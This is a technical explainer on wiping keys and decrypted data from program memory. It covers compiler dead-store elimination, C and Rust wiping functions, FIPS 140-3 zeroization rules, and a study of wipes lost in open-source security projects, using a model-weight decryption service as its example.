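# Wiping keys and decrypted data from program memory

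## Secrets in memory and the purpose of wiping them

Wiping a secret, also called zeroizing it, means overwriting it in a program's memory, usually with zeros, once the program no longer needs it. Cryptographic libraries wipe keys, password managers wipe passwords, and the US and Canadian governments expect wiping from the cryptographic software they buy. Without a wipe, old data stays in memory until something else overwrites it. *Shredding Your Garbage* (Chow, Pfaff and colleagues, 2005) noted that operating systems, browsers and word processors took no measures to remove data promptly, and showed that data could then remain in memory for days or weeks, even across a reboot.

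Overwriting a secret can take a single line of code, but it can fail in two ways. The compiler may delete the line because the program never reads the zeros, an optimization called dead-store elimination. Or the line may run but clear only one copy of the secret, while others made by a library, the compiler or the language runtime remain elsewhere in memory. A copy that stays in memory after the program has finished with it is a leftover copy.

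### Registers, stack, heap and pages

Registers are small slots inside the processor that hold the values it is working on. An ordinary register on a server processor holds 8 bytes. Vector registers are larger because they are built for working on many numbers at once, and one vector register can hold a whole 32-byte key. *Lixom* (Hornetz, Gerlach and Schwarz) gives their total size on x86 chips with the AVX2 instructions as 512 bytes, and describes this as ample for many cryptographic algorithms. Programs overwrite registers constantly, so secrets rarely last there. But when the operating system pauses a program, it saves the registers to memory, so a key can end up in memory even if the program never wrote it there.

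The stack holds the local variables of functions. Each call reserves part of the stack and releases it on return. Releasing it only moves a pointer, so the bytes stay until a later call overwrites them. A later call with smaller variables may overwrite only some of them.

Larger or longer-lived data goes on the heap. A C program requests a heap block with `malloc` and returns it with `free`, which only marks the block as available. The old contents remain, except for a few bytes that the allocator may use for bookkeeping. *Shredding Your Garbage* (Roitzsch, 2008), a set of slides on the work of Chow and colleagues, shows the life of heap data as a sequence: allocate, write, read, free, allocate again, write again. The data disappears at the last step, and the program does not control when that happens.

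The operating system hands out memory for the stack and the heap in pages, which are blocks of usually 4,096 bytes. Mainstream operating systems fill a page with zeros before giving it to a different process, so an ordinary program cannot collect other programs' secrets by requesting memory and reading what is in it. Most leftover copies are therefore exposed only to code in the same process, because a process reuses its own freed blocks without clearing them, and to readers with more privilege than an ordinary process has. Linux by default clears a page when it hands the page out, not when it takes the page back, so the memory of a program that has exited can hold its old contents until the space is needed again.

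### A service that decrypts model weights

The example throughout is a service that starts up on a machine with several GPUs, the processors that run large AI models. The service fetches a data key, the 32-byte symmetric key that decrypts a file of model weights. It then decrypts the file and loads the weights onto the GPUs. The model has 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, so the plaintext weights (the decrypted parameters, which the program stores in large arrays called tensors) take up 140 GB. The cipher is AES-256, a standard choice for 32-byte keys.

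| Step | Secrets in memory | When the service has finished with them |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the data key | The service's credential for the key server; the session keys of the encrypted connection; the server's reply, often with the data key written out as text; the 32 bytes decoded from it | When the connection closes and the cipher is ready (the credential may have to stay) |
| Set up the cipher | The cryptographic library's own copy of the key; the 240 bytes of round keys that AES-256 derives from it | After the last block of the file |
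| Decrypt the file | Buffers of decrypted bytes; round keys and plaintext in registers | As soon as each buffer's contents have moved on |
| Build the tensors | Up to 140 GB of plaintext weights in the machine's main memory | When the GPUs have their copy |
| Load the GPUs | Pieces of the weights in page-locked memory, which the system fixes in place so that a GPU can copy from it directly; the weights in GPU memory | After each transfer for the page-locked memory; at shutdown for the GPUs |

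The data key takes up less than one per cent of a page of memory, while the plaintext weights fill about 34 million pages. Anyone who has the encrypted file and obtains a single copy of the 32-byte key can decrypt the whole file. The round keys are just as dangerous, since the first 32 bytes of an AES-256 key schedule are the key itself. A leaked page of weights reveals only 2,048 of the model's 70 billion parameters. An attacker with a bug that returned 64 kilobytes at a time would need more than two million non-overlapping reads to collect the whole model, but only one lucky read to collect the key.

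The service could also, in principle, wipe the data key a few minutes after it starts, but the weights have to stay in GPU memory for as long as the model answers requests, which may be months. Wiping the copies of the weights in main memory doesn't remove the GPU copy.

### Who could read a leftover copy

Most people who write wiping code have in mind an attacker who exploits a memory-disclosure bug, a flaw that lets an outsider read parts of a program's memory, for instance by getting a server to send back more bytes than it should. Such a bug can expose freed heap blocks and abandoned parts of the stack. The operating system's page clearing doesn't prevent this, because the bytes never left the process. *Known security limitations*, from the Python package python-cryptography, describes the purpose of wiping as protecting keys from attackers with access to deallocated memory, as an extra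 layer of defense against bugs that leak it.

The same maintainers do not wipe memory by default and do not think the risk is high for most users. They cite the secure coding guidelines of CERT, a software security group at Carnegie Mellon University, which rate the problem as medium in severity, unlikely to occur and likely to take a lot of work to fix. That seems fair for most programs, but less so for a service in which one short key opens a file that someone would work hard to steal.

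Linux lets a process attach to another process under the same user account, as a debugger would, and read its memory, unless an administrator has restricted this. The attached process can read secrets still in use as easily as leftover ones, so wiping only shortens the time during which there are secrets to find. SUSE's (2025) security policy for its build of the OpenSSL cryptographic library relies on the operating system to keep processes apart and prohibits debugging and tracing tools such as gdb and strace. An operator who uses one is no longer running the government-validated configuration.

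An administrator can read everything, and so can an intruder with an administrator's powers. Hornetz and colleagues designed their system, which hides keys inside executable code that nobody can read as data, to withstand an attacker who fully controls the kernel of a virtual machine. Such an attacker can read and remap memory at will and interrupt the program at any moment. If the interrupt came while a key was in the registers, the attacker would get the key. To prevent this, the hypervisor, the software layer beneath the virtual machine, overwrites the vector registers before it returns control to the guest kernel.

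Ordinary wiping can help protect a data key from an administrator who gains control later, but not from one who is already watching when the key arrives. If the service removes every copy of the key at nine o'clock, an intruder who gains control at ten cannot read it from memory, whatever their privileges, though they can still copy the weights on the GPUs.

Some processors weaken the boundary between processes. Attacks such as Meltdown and Foreshadow exploit the way a processor runs instructions before checking whether the program is allowed to, and they leak data across security domains to code with no special rights. Many systems still run on vulnerable hardware, according to Hornetz and colleagues. On those machines, other programs may be able to read secrets despite page clearing.

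An attacker with physical access to a machine does not need an account on it to read secrets from memory. Memory chips hold their contents for a short while after the power goes off, and for longer when cold. In a cold-boot attack, the attacker restarts the machine into other software, or moves the chips to another machine, and reads what is left. This can expose any leftover copy of a secret, including copies in pages that the operating system has taken back but not yet cleared.

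The contents of memory also reach storage through swapping (the operating system moves pages to disk when memory runs short), crash dumps and logs. Roitzsch points out that most of this happens outside the application's control.

### Shortening a secret's life and proving it gone

People may want wiping for either of two purposes, which have different standards of success. The more modest one is to shorten the time a secret stays in memory. Each successful wipe helps with this, even if others fail. An attacker is less likely to find a data key that sits in one place for two minutes than one that sits in four places for a month.

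Chow and colleagues worked toward this aim with secure deallocation, in which the system clears memory when a program frees it. Roitzsch describes this as a conservative heuristic. Nobody can generally tell when a program has used a piece of data for the last time, but a correct program never needs the old contents of memory it has freed, so clearing them at that point should not introduce errors. The method also doesn't require knowing which data is secret. Chow and colleagues found that it generally cleared data immediately after its last use. It cannot clear a secret in memory that the program never frees, such as a key in a variable that exists for as long as the service runs.

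The ambitious aim is to establish that no copy of the secret remains in any register, stack slice, heap block or page it might have passed through. A single surviving copy refutes that claim. Reading the source code is not enough to establish it, because compilers and runtimes make copies that don't appear in the source. Searching a dump of the program's memory is better, but it finds only copies in the forms searched for. A dump with no match for a key's 32 bytes may still contain the key written out as text, or round keys from which an attacker could work it out.

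In the example, the ambitious aim makes sense for the data key once decryption is over. It makes sense for the weights only in main memory, because the GPUs have to keep their copies of the weights.

### What FIPS 140-3 requires

The best-known formal requirement for wiping is in FIPS 140-3, the standard for cryptographic modules that US federal agencies must follow when they use cryptography to protect sensitive information. A module is the hardware or software that does the cryptography, inside an explicitly defined boundary. NIST, the US standards agency, published the standard as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It is only a few pages long and takes its technical content from the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. ISO/IEC has since published a newer edition, *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), but NIST still directs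 vendors to the 2012 edition on its *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* page, last updated in April 2026.

ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012) devotes a clause to zeroization. A module must provide a way to zeroize every unprotected key and other sensitive parameter within it, and zeroized values must not be retrievable. The strictness of the rules depends on which of four security levels the vendor is aiming for. At Level 1, the lowest, the operator may zeroize the values by a procedure outside the module's control, such as reformatting a disk. From Level 2 up, the module must overwrite the values itself, clear temporary values once it no longer needs them, and signal when it has finished. Schaffer's *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (2020) specifies that modules at all four levels must hold back data output while they zeroize.

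NIST also publishes implementation guidance, which interprets the requirements for vendors and testing laboratories. *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists the changes to this guidance up to the current version of November 20, 2026. The most recent change concerning zeroization was on September 2, 2025, when NIST removed a paragraph about operator procedures from the entry on the completion signal, because those procedures belong to Level 1 and the signal requirement does not cover them.

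SUSE's policy for its OpenSSL module gives three ways to clear secrets from memory. The module clears some intermediate values automatically, and it clears keys when the application frees the object that holds them. The third method is to unload and reload the module. SUSE justifies this by saying that memory loses its contents within nanoseconds when the power goes off. But reloading a library does not turn the power off, and memory chips keep their contents for longer than that, which is why cold-boot attacks work. NIST says that conforming to the standard is not enough to ensure that a particular module is secure.

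For the example service, the module's boundary is the more serious limit. The application passes the data key to OpenSSL as a plaintext parameter. The module wipes its own copy when the application frees the cipher object, but it doesn't wipe the application's original or the server reply the key came from, because both are outside its boundary. SUSE makes the application responsible for calling the right wiping functions.

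The plaintext weights are even further out of scope. ISO/IEC define a critical security parameter as information whose disclosure or modification can compromise the security of the module, such as keys, passwords and PINs. Stealing all 140 GB of weights would not compromise the module. The service could therefore use a validated module, follow every instruction in the module's policy, and still leave the entire model in freed memory.

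## What language standards and wiping functions guarantee

In C, the part of the example service that fetches the data key, uses it and wipes it might look like this:

```c
void load_weights(void)
{
    unsigned char key[32];

    fetch_key(key, sizeof key);
    decrypt_file("weights.enc", key);
    memset(key, 0, sizeof key);
}
```

`memset` is a standard function that fills a block of memory with a chosen value, and here it writes 32 zero bytes. With optimization on, GCC and Clang, the two main open-source C compilers, usually leave this call out of the finished program, which the language allows.

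### Why a compiler may delete a wipe

The C standard defines what a program means using an imaginary computer, the abstract machine, which carries out every statement as written. A compiler doesn't have to reproduce those steps, but the program it produces must have the same observable behavior, meaning the same output to files and interactive devices and the same accesses to volatile objects (variables declared with the keyword `volatile`). Programmers call this the as-if rule, because the compiled program must behave as if it had followed the steps.

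The contents of ordinary memory are not part of observable behavior. A compiler can therefore analyze the `memset` in `load_weights` like this:

1. `key` is a local variable, so it stops existing when the function returns.
2. Nothing in the function reads `key` after the `memset`.
3. `fetch_key` and `decrypt_file` received the address of `key` and may have stored it. But neither runs again before the return, and no correct program uses the address of a variable that no longer exists.
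4. No correct program can tell whether the zeros ever reached memory, so the `memset` is a dead store and dead-store elimination removes it.

The function then returns and leaves the 32-byte key on the stack. The same thing happens on the heap when a program calls `memset` and then `free`. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) opens with this example.

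A harmless-looking edit can cause the compiler to remove a wipe it previously kept. Suppose `load_weights` called a logging routine after the `memset`. Unless the compiler could see the code of all these functions, it would have to assume that the routine might use the stored address to read the zeros, so it would keep the wipe. If someone later moved the logging call above the `memset`, the compiler would remove the wipe.

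Yang and colleagues trace programmers' complaints about this back to 2002, when a GCC user filed a bug report titled "Optimizer Removes Code Necessary for Security". They borrow the term "correctness-security gap" for the difference between translations that are correct under the standard and those a security-minded programmer would accept.

Compiling without optimization keeps the wipe, since GCC and Clang start deleting dead stores only at the first optimization level, but it can make the whole program much slower. The option `-fno-builtin-memset` is more selective and tells the compiler not to substitute its own built-in version of `memset`. Yang and colleagues found that this option fails on common Linux setups. When a program is compiled with the extra bounds checks of glibc, the GNU C Library, the library's header file replaces `memset` with a short function that calls the compiler's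 built-in version directly, and the compiler can delete that call.

### Can a compiler check for the leak?

A compiler could in principle delete dead stores and then check whether it had exposed a secret. Deng and Namjoshi proved in *Securing A Compiler Transformation* that this check is far harder than checking that the program still works.

They used a small programming language with assignments, conditions and loops, in which each input is either secret or public. A program leaks if two runs with the same public input but different secrets produce different output, or if both runs finish and leave different values in some variable. An optimization is correct if the output stays the same for every input. It is secure if the optimized program leaks only in cases where the original also did. By these definitions, deleting the `memset` from `load_weights` is correct but insecure, because two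 different keys from the server then leave different values in `key`, which the `memset` would have set to 32 zeros.

A checker can verify correctness in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the program. Given both versions of the program and a list of the deleted stores, it confirms that each deleted store was dead and that nothing else changed.

No algorithm can always settle the security question. Deng and Namjoshi prove this with a short construction. Take any program Y that has no input or output. Then build two programs around it, where `h` is a secret input and `l` is an ordinary variable:

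- P runs Y, copies `h` into `l`, and sets `l` to zero.
- Q runs Y and copies `h` into `l`. The final wipe is gone.

If Y finishes, Q leaves the secret in `l` and P doesn't, so the deletion caused a leak. If Y runs forever, neither program reaches the copy, so neither leaks. A checker that was always right could therefore determine whether an arbitrary program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

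Limiting programs to a finite number of states makes the question decidable but still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. Even for programs without loops, the question is co-NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method for either class of problem. Deng and Namjoshi explain that finding leaks differs from checking correctness because a checker can judge correctness one run at a time but must compare pairs of runs to find a leak.

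The theorem concerns exact answers, and a compiler can manage with a cautious one. In the construction above, it could simply assume that Y finishes and keep the wipe. Deng and Namjoshi advise compiler writers to take this route and build security into the optimization instead of checking for leaks afterwards. Their own version of dead-store elimination first runs a taint analysis, which marks every variable that may depend on a secret. It then deletes a dead store to a variable in only three cases:

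- Every path from the store to the end of the program passes through another assignment to the same variable.
- The variable holds nothing secret just before the store, and nothing secret at the end of the program.
- The variable holds nothing secret just before the store, no other assignment to it can follow, and every path through the program includes the store.

The wipe in `load_weights` meets none of these conditions, so the algorithm keeps it. If a program sets a secret variable to 0 and then to 5, the algorithm removes one assignment and keeps the other, which is enough to destroy the secret. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and has been proved to introduce no new leaks. It may keep some stores that it could safely delete, and it does not fix leaks already in the original program.

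Besides eliminating dead stores, modern compilers convert programs to static single assignment (SSA) form, which is also risky because every assignment creates a new variable. A wipe then writes zero to a new variable, while the old one may still hold the secret. Deng and Namjoshi show that this conversion is inherently insecure, and in later work they restore a program's security after the passes that depend on SSA.

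All of this requires the compiler to identify which inputs are secret, and standard C provides no way to mark them. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem with a modified Clang that keeps any dead store the programmer might have meant as a wipe. Programmers using an ordinary compiler have to protect their own wipes from removal.

### Writing through volatile pointers

The obvious tool is `volatile`, because accesses to volatile objects are part of observable behavior. The usual wiping function writes zeros through a pointer to volatile data:

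```c
void wipe(void *buf, size_t len)
{
    volatile unsigned char *p = buf;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
        p[i] = 0;
}
```

Yang and colleagues found that this method worked on GCC, Clang and Microsoft's compiler. They rated it "effective in practice", meaning that it passed every test but isn't guaranteed to work. A paper for WG14, the C standards committee, points out that the rule in C11, the 2011 edition of the standard, covers objects declared volatile. `key` is an ordinary array, and only the pointer `p` describes it as volatile. C11 lets each compiler define whether a write through such a pointer counts as a volatile access.

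*Erasing Sensitive Data*, a chapter of the glibc manual, rejects wiping through a `volatile` pointer because some compilers ignore the qualifier and delete the wipe. The chapter doesn't name these compilers, and Yang and colleagues found that none of the three they tested did this, so the method seems risky rather than useless.

The standards also now protect more uses of `volatile`. A proposal to WG21, the C++ committee, extended the protection from volatile objects to any access through a volatile expression, and a comment by DB (2017) in *Need documentation on the intended semantics of "volatile" (in C)* reports that it was adopted. C23, the 2023 edition of the C standard, made a similar change, according to a reader's comment under an answer by Bollinger in *non conforming optimizations of volatile in gcc 11 1*. Bollinger's answer warns against relying on the wording, because GCC 11.1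 had optimized code in a way that defeated the programmer's evident purpose in using `volatile`.

Declaring `key` itself volatile would satisfy even the narrow reading of C11, but Sourceware warns that this makes the problem worse, because the variable then stays in memory for its whole lifetime and the compiler makes more copies of it. A volatile key is also awkward to use, because most cryptographic functions accept ordinary pointers, and C does not define what happens when code reads a volatile object through one.

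OpenSSL 1.0.2 instead stored the address of `memset` in a volatile variable and called the function through it. The compiler has to load the address each time, so it cannot assume that the call leads to `memset`. This variable really is a volatile object, but the standard only requires the compiler to read it. A compiler could generate code that loads the address, compares it with that of `memset`, and skips the wipe if they match. Yang and colleagues knew of no compiler that does this and thought it unlikely.

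### Hiding the wipe from the optimizer

A compiler deletes a wipe only if it can recognize it. The simplest way to prevent this is to put the wiping function in a separate source file. Compilers normally process one file at a time, so when the compiler processes `load_weights`, it doesn't have the wiping function's code and has to keep the call. Link-time optimization removes this protection because it lets the compiler process all the files together and detect that the function only calls `memset`.

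Weak symbols are a more elaborate way to keep the compiler from removing a wipe. GCC and Clang let a programmer mark a function as weak, so that another part of the program can replace it at link time. OpenBSD's wiping function calls `memset` and then passes the buffer to a weak function that does nothing. Because a replacement might read the buffer, the compiler has to leave the zeros in place. But link-time optimization can determine that no replacement exists and then remove both the empty function and the wipe. Yang and colleagues rate weak symbols as flawed for this reason.

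Assembly code hides a wipe from the compiler's optimizer more reliably, because compilers do most of their optimizing on an intermediate form of the program before it becomes machine instructions. OpenSSL's function `OPENSSL_cleanse` uses assembly if it has a version for the processor, and the volatile function pointer if it doesn't. Yang and colleagues rate the assembly approach as effective unless a tool optimizes the assembly when it links the program. However, developers have to write and maintain a version for each type of processor.

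Older versions of OpenSSL tried to make the wipe look like useful work. They filled the buffer with changing values instead of zeros and used the result to update a global counter. A compiler could determine that the wipe was unnecessary only through a computationally intensive analysis of the whole program, but the function was notoriously slow. The small C library musl uses a related trick in its password-hashing code. After hashing the real password, it runs the same function on a test password. The second run checks the function against a known answer and also overwrites what the first run left on the stack and in registers.

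### A memory barrier that takes the pointer

Many wiping functions now call an ordinary `memset` and follow it with an empty piece of assembly code:

```c
memset(key, 0, sizeof key);
__asm__ __volatile__("" : : "r"(key) : "memory");
```

The second line, called a memory barrier, adds no instructions to the program, but it makes the compiler treat the line as code that receives the key's address (`"r"(key)`) and may read or change memory (`"memory"`). Because such code could read the buffer, the compiler must write the zeros first. It can still use its fastest code for the `memset`, so this method is faster than writing single bytes through a volatile pointer.

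Clang may still remove the `memset` if the assembly code has `"memory"` but isn't given the buffer's address, because the code may then have no way to reach the buffer. GCC's documentation suggests that `"memory"` alone should be enough, and it worked for Yang and colleagues on GCC.

The Linux kernel function `memzero_explicit` took several attempts to get right. Its first barrier only hid the pointer's value from the compiler, which did not reliably stop dead-store elimination. A patch by mancha security (*lib*) therefore replaced it with a general memory barrier, and a later version added the pointer as an input.

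The method works only with GCC, Clang and compilers that imitate them. Yang and colleagues also warn that its effect can change without notice, as it had already done.

### Functions supplied by the platform

A wiping function that comes with the operating system or the C library has an advantage over all these tricks because its maintainers promise it will keep working. On Windows, that function is `SecureZeroMemory`. Microsoft's compiler never removes a call to it, and Yang and colleagues rate it as effective without reservation. Its only weakness is that programs for other systems can't use it.

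OpenBSD introduced `explicit_bzero`, which takes a buffer and a length and writes zeros. It contains the weak function described above, but its main protection comes from being in a shared library, a separate file that a program loads when it starts. OpenBSD and FreeBSD keep their C library in such a file, so the compiler has no access to the function's code while it builds the program. Building the library into the program and turning on link-time optimization removes that separation. Yang and colleagues therefore rate the function as effective only with a shared library.

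glibc also has `explicit_bzero`, and Sourceware spells out what callers can expect: the zeros always reach memory, even if no correct program could read them back. The compiler may still optimize the call in other ways, for instance by replacing it with direct writes. The function also clears only the buffer it receives. It cannot reach copies in registers or in temporary stack space, because such copies do not appear in the source code.

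`explicit_bzero` can do harm when a small secret, such as an 8-byte session token, is kept only in a register. The function needs an address, so the compiler copies the secret to memory just before the call. The function then clears the copy but leaves the original in the register. Sourceware still recommends using it in most situations.

C11 offered a standard alternative called `memset_s`. Its rules require the function to write to memory whether or not anything reads the result, which is exactly the promise that `memset` lacks. It takes two sizes:

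```c
memset_s(key, sizeof key, 0, sizeof key);
```

The function takes two sizes, the size of the buffer and the number of bytes to write. It writes only as many bytes as the smaller of the two, to prevent a buffer overflow if the second number comes from an untrusted source. A programmer who passes zero for either size therefore wipes nothing.

Few programs could use `memset_s`. It belongs to Annex K, an optional part of the standard that a library has to adopt as a whole. Yang and colleagues found no mainstream support for it in 2017. In *memset_explicit*, Ojeda (2021) listed GCC, Clang, and the Microsoft and Intel compilers as not defining the macro that indicates support for the annex. A 2015 paper to the standards committee had recommended removing Annex K.

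### What C23 requires of `memset_explicit`

Ojeda proposed a simpler function for C23, `memset_explicit`, with the same arguments as `memset`. In August 2020, the committee voted 14 to none in favor of the idea of a wiping function that compilers may not remove. It found the wording much harder, because the standard describes programs in terms of an abstract machine that has no leftover memory for an attacker to read. An ordinary rule about program behavior therefore could not express the function's purpose.

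The committee settled for a statement of intent, giving the function's purpose as "to make sensitive information stored in the object inaccessible". A footnote adds that the write should always happen, regardless of optimization. Ojeda had also proposed a note that an implementation might clear other copies of the data, such as those in registers or in pages swapped to disk. In March 2021, eight members voted for such a note, seven voted against and six abstained, and the committee recorded no clear consensus.

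This left room for argument about what a library has to do. The developers of LLVM's C library, part of the same project as Clang, debated the question publicly in *Implement `memset_explicit`*. Some recalled committee members wanting a good version to flush the processor's caches as well. Zeros written by a processor may stay in its cache for a while, and the memory chips hold the secret until the zeros reach them. Other programs that read the address get the zeros, so the delay matters mainly for an attacker who reads the chips directly, as in a cold-boot attack.

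One developer objected that the statement of purpose meant nothing and asked whether a version that waited ten seconds and then switched the machine off would conform. This developer considered only the footnote a usable requirement, and said a memory barrier satisfied it. Another pointed out that the OpenSSL and OpenBSD developers had never found it necessary to flush caches, although both projects use assembly code. Ballman (2024), in *[libc][c23] add memset_explicit*, who represented LLVM on the C committee, accepted a `memset` with a barrier as a first version, but not as the final one unless the standard changed. After a call between the two, Desaulniers (2024), in *[libc][c23] add memset_explicit* wrote that they might suggest clearer wording to the committee and could add further protections later.

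LLVM chose the minimum and left open the option of stronger measures. That seems reasonable, since a program that has to run with several C libraries can't rely on anything beyond the minimum. In the example service, calling `memset_explicit` sets the 32 bytes of `key` to zero, but portable code can't assume that the call affects caches or other copies.

### Which C libraries have these functions in 2026

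The GNU C Library, which most Linux distributions use, added `memset_explicit` only in version 2.43, released in January 2026. Ubuntu adopted that version for its "Resolute" release. In April, gniibe proposed that *libgcrypt*, GnuPG's cryptographic library, use the function where it is available.

Other systems had `memset_explicit` earlier. The Android Open Source Project's *Add C23's memset_explicit()* (2022) added it to Android's library. In *lib/libc/string*, fuz (2024) modeled FreeBSD's version on `explicit_bzero` but left out the weak function. NetBSD's *explicit_memset* (2024) describes it as a second name for a function that the system already had. The main library still without it is musl, which many small Linux systems use. A Google developer asked about the delay and mentioned growing portability problems. In *c23 memset_explicit()*, Felker (2025) replied that nothing was blocking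 the function and that he had not yet started merging the C23 additions.

| C library | Wiping functions | Versions and dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| glibc | `explicit_bzero`, `memset_explicit` | `memset_explicit` since 2.43 (January 2026) | Sourceware; GNU C Library |
| musl | `explicit_bzero` | No `memset_explicit` as of June 2025 | Felker |
| Android | `memset_explicit` | Added in 2022 | Android Open Source Project |
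| LLVM libc | `memset_explicit` | Added in 2024 | LLVM |
| FreeBSD | `explicit_bzero`, `memset_explicit` | `explicit_bzero` since 11; review of `memset_explicit` opened in October 2024 and since closed | Yang and colleagues; fuz |
| NetBSD | `explicit_memset`, `memset_explicit` | Since 7.0 and 11.0 respectively | NetBSD |
| OpenBSD | `explicit_bzero` | Since 5.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| Windows | `SecureZeroMemory` | | Yang and colleagues |

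Portable programs still need a fallback for older systems, and for musl until it adds the function. The usual approach is to try the platform's function first, then a volatile pointer or a barrier. Even when the library has a sound function, programmers may not call it everywhere they should.

### How Rust's zeroize works

Rust programs face the same problem, because the standard Rust compiler uses LLVM, the same optimizer as Clang. Most of them rely on a package called zeroize from the RustCrypto project. With it, the service could handle the data key like this:

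```rust
let mut key = Zeroizing::new([0u8; 32]);
fetch_key(&mut *key);
decrypt_file("weights.enc", &*key);
// the drop handler wipes key at the end of this block
```

`Zeroizing` is a wrapper around the 32 bytes. A Rust type can have a drop handler, a function that runs automatically when a value goes out of scope. The wrapper's drop handler wipes its contents, so the programmer can't forget the call and an early return doesn't skip it. Ojeda points out that in C++ an exception can jump past a `memset` at the end of a function. A panic, Rust's nearest equivalent to an exception, normally runs the drop handlers, but they do not run if the program aborts.

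A programmer can also call the method `zeroize()` directly, but RustCrypto's *Crate zeroize* advises against offering it on types that always hold a secret, such as a key. The object would still exist after the wipe, and other code could then encrypt data with an all-zero key. Such types should wipe themselves only in their drop handler. RustCrypto provides a label, `ZeroizeOnDrop`, for types that do this, but the label alone wipes nothing. Types that Rust copies automatically can't have a drop handler, so the programmer has to wipe those by hand.

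The wipe is a loop of volatile writes, one for each element. RustCrypto says without qualification that its crate "guarantees the zeroing operation can't be 'optimized away' by the compiler". This guarantee relies on how LLVM treats volatile accesses. RustCrypto once worried that mixing volatile and ordinary accesses to the same memory was undefined behavior, which would have voided the guarantee. After a discussion with the group that works out Rust's rules for unsafe code, the Rust project removed the wording that had caused the worry.

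For years, zeroize followed the writes with a compiler fence, an instruction to the compiler not to move memory accesses across that point. RustCrypto described the fence as a precaution to help keep later reads from moving ahead of the wipe. In GitHub's *Why does Zeroize use a fence?*, developers questioned whether it did anything. The user who opened the discussion, oconnor663 (2023), noted that a thread always sees its own writes in order, and that a compiler fence does not control what other threads see. The package's maintainer, Tony Arcieri, could not find a good justification for it either.

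In the same discussion, Ralf Jung, who works on the formal rules of Rust, confirmed that the volatile writes were well defined but added that Rust offers "no language level guarantee that this will eliminate all copies". He thought a proper guarantee would first require the language to have a concept of a secret. Another Rust developer, Amanieu, said that zeroize ensures that one copy of the data becomes zeros, but the compiler can still make others. RustCrypto warns that moving a value, growing a buffer or spilling a register can leave copies behind.

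RustCrypto's *zeroize 1.9.0* (2026), released on June 12, replaced the fence with a function called `optimization_barrier`. On common processors, the function is an empty piece of assembly code that takes a pointer to the data, much like the barrier in C. On other processors, it uses `black_box`, a standard Rust function that discourages optimization, and a volatile read inside a function that RustCrypto asks the compiler not to merge into its caller. The Rust documentation warns programmers not to rely on `black_box` for security.

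newpavlov (2025), who proposed the new barrier, also wanted to drop the volatile writes. A compiler can combine ordinary writes into fewer and larger ones, and the barrier would stop it from deleting them. Arcieri objected, because the volatile writes were what the package's stated guarantee rested on, and called it unacceptable for `black_box` to be the only defense anywhere. The released code keeps both: RustCrypto performs the volatile writes and then calls the barrier.

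The developers also disagreed about how far to trust assembly code. According to Jung, the Rust compiler may not analyze the instructions inside an assembly block, but LLVM's documentation does not yet guarantee this. newpavlov worried about tools such as BOLT, which optimize a program after the compiler has finished. Such a tool may not be able to tell a write that began as volatile from any other, so it could remove any of these wipes. The compiler might also, in theory, zero a fresh copy of the buffer and pass that copy's address to the barrier. Neither developer knew of a tool that does these things. But Jung concluded that reliable wiping is formally impossible under Rust's current rules, and he saw little the Rust compiler could do about it until LLVM supports it properly.

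## Tests of whether wipes survive compilation

A program still produces the right output after the compiler removes a wipe, so its ordinary tests still pass. Yang and colleagues warn that regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to catch broken features, cannot detect a faulty wiping function for this reason. Even a test written specifically for the wipe can mislead. If a developer added code to `load_weights` that read `key` after the `memset` and checked for 32 zeros, the compiler might keep the `memset` only because the check reads the zeros. Or it might determine in advance that the check must succeed, and delete both. Either way, the test would pass without showing whether the wipe survives in the release build, which doesn't contain the check. It is more reliable to inspect the compiler's output for the release build itself.

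### Eleven security projects in 2016

Yang and colleagues did this for eleven well-known open-source security projects, using the latest stable versions as of October 9, 2016. They modified Clang 3.9 to print a report whenever it deleted a write because nothing used the memory afterwards. They ignored a deleted write if a later one overwrote the same memory, since that would destroy the secret anyway. They then compiled each project with its default optimization settings, picked out the wipes from the reports by hand, and judged which ones covered sensitive data.

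Clang deleted 51 wipes in total, 32 of them on sensitive data.

| Project | Wipes deleted | On sensitive data | Rating by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 15 | 9 | Flawed |
| OpenVPN | 8 | 8 | Flawed |
| Kerberos | 10 | 2 | Flawed |
| Libsodium | 0 | 0 | Flawed |
| Tarsnap | 11 | 10 | Inconsistent |
| Libgcrypt | 2 | 2 | Inconsistent |
| Crypto++ | 1 | 1 | Inconsistent |
| Tor | 4 | 0 | Inconsistent |
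| Bitcoin | 0 | 0 | Effective |
| OpenSSH | 0 | 0 | Effective |
| OpenSSL | 0 | 0 | Effective |

"Flawed" means that the project's wiping function could fail in at least one configuration. "Inconsistent" means that the function was sound but the developers had called plain `memset` in some places instead. The ratings don't exactly match the leaks. Libsodium's function relied on weak symbols on some systems, but its build did not use link-time optimization and lost no wipes. Tor lost four wipes, none of which covered a secret. That leaves six projects in which Clang removed wipes of sensitive data.

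OpenVPN, a program for private network connections, is the clearest example. Its developers wiped secrets with a macro called `CLEAR`, which was another name for `memset`. The function `key_method_1_read` processed key material from the other end of a connection and held a session key in a local variable. It called `CLEAR(key)`, marked the connection as authenticated and returned. Clang deleted the wipe, as it would in `load_weights`, and the key stayed on the stack. All eight wipes that compilation removed from OpenVPN used this macro.

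Counting deleted calls can understate the damage, because one deletion can affect many parts of a program. The developers of NSS, a cryptographic library, used its function for clearing and freeing sensitive memory throughout the code. One of the deleted calls was in the code that this function is based on.

Most of the developers accepted the findings. Kerberos, Libgcrypt and Crypto++ patched their code. Tarsnap had already fixed its ten sensitive cases, though not yet in a stable release. OpenVPN's developers had opened a ticket about the problem 12 days before they heard from Yang and colleagues. They replaced many of the `CLEAR` calls but did not change the macro because so much of the program used it. NSS and Tor had not fixed their code when the paper came out. None of the cases received a CVE number, the public identifier for a vulnerability, because an attacker would also need a separate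 memory-disclosure bug.

A good rating applies only to the version tested. In February 2026, embetrix (*security*, 2026) proposed replacing plain `memset` calls in Bitcoin, one of the three projects that had passed. The calls cleared AES-256 round keys and, after a failed import, a secret key. embetrix argued that a compiler can delete these calls, which is weaker evidence than a compiled program from which they are missing.

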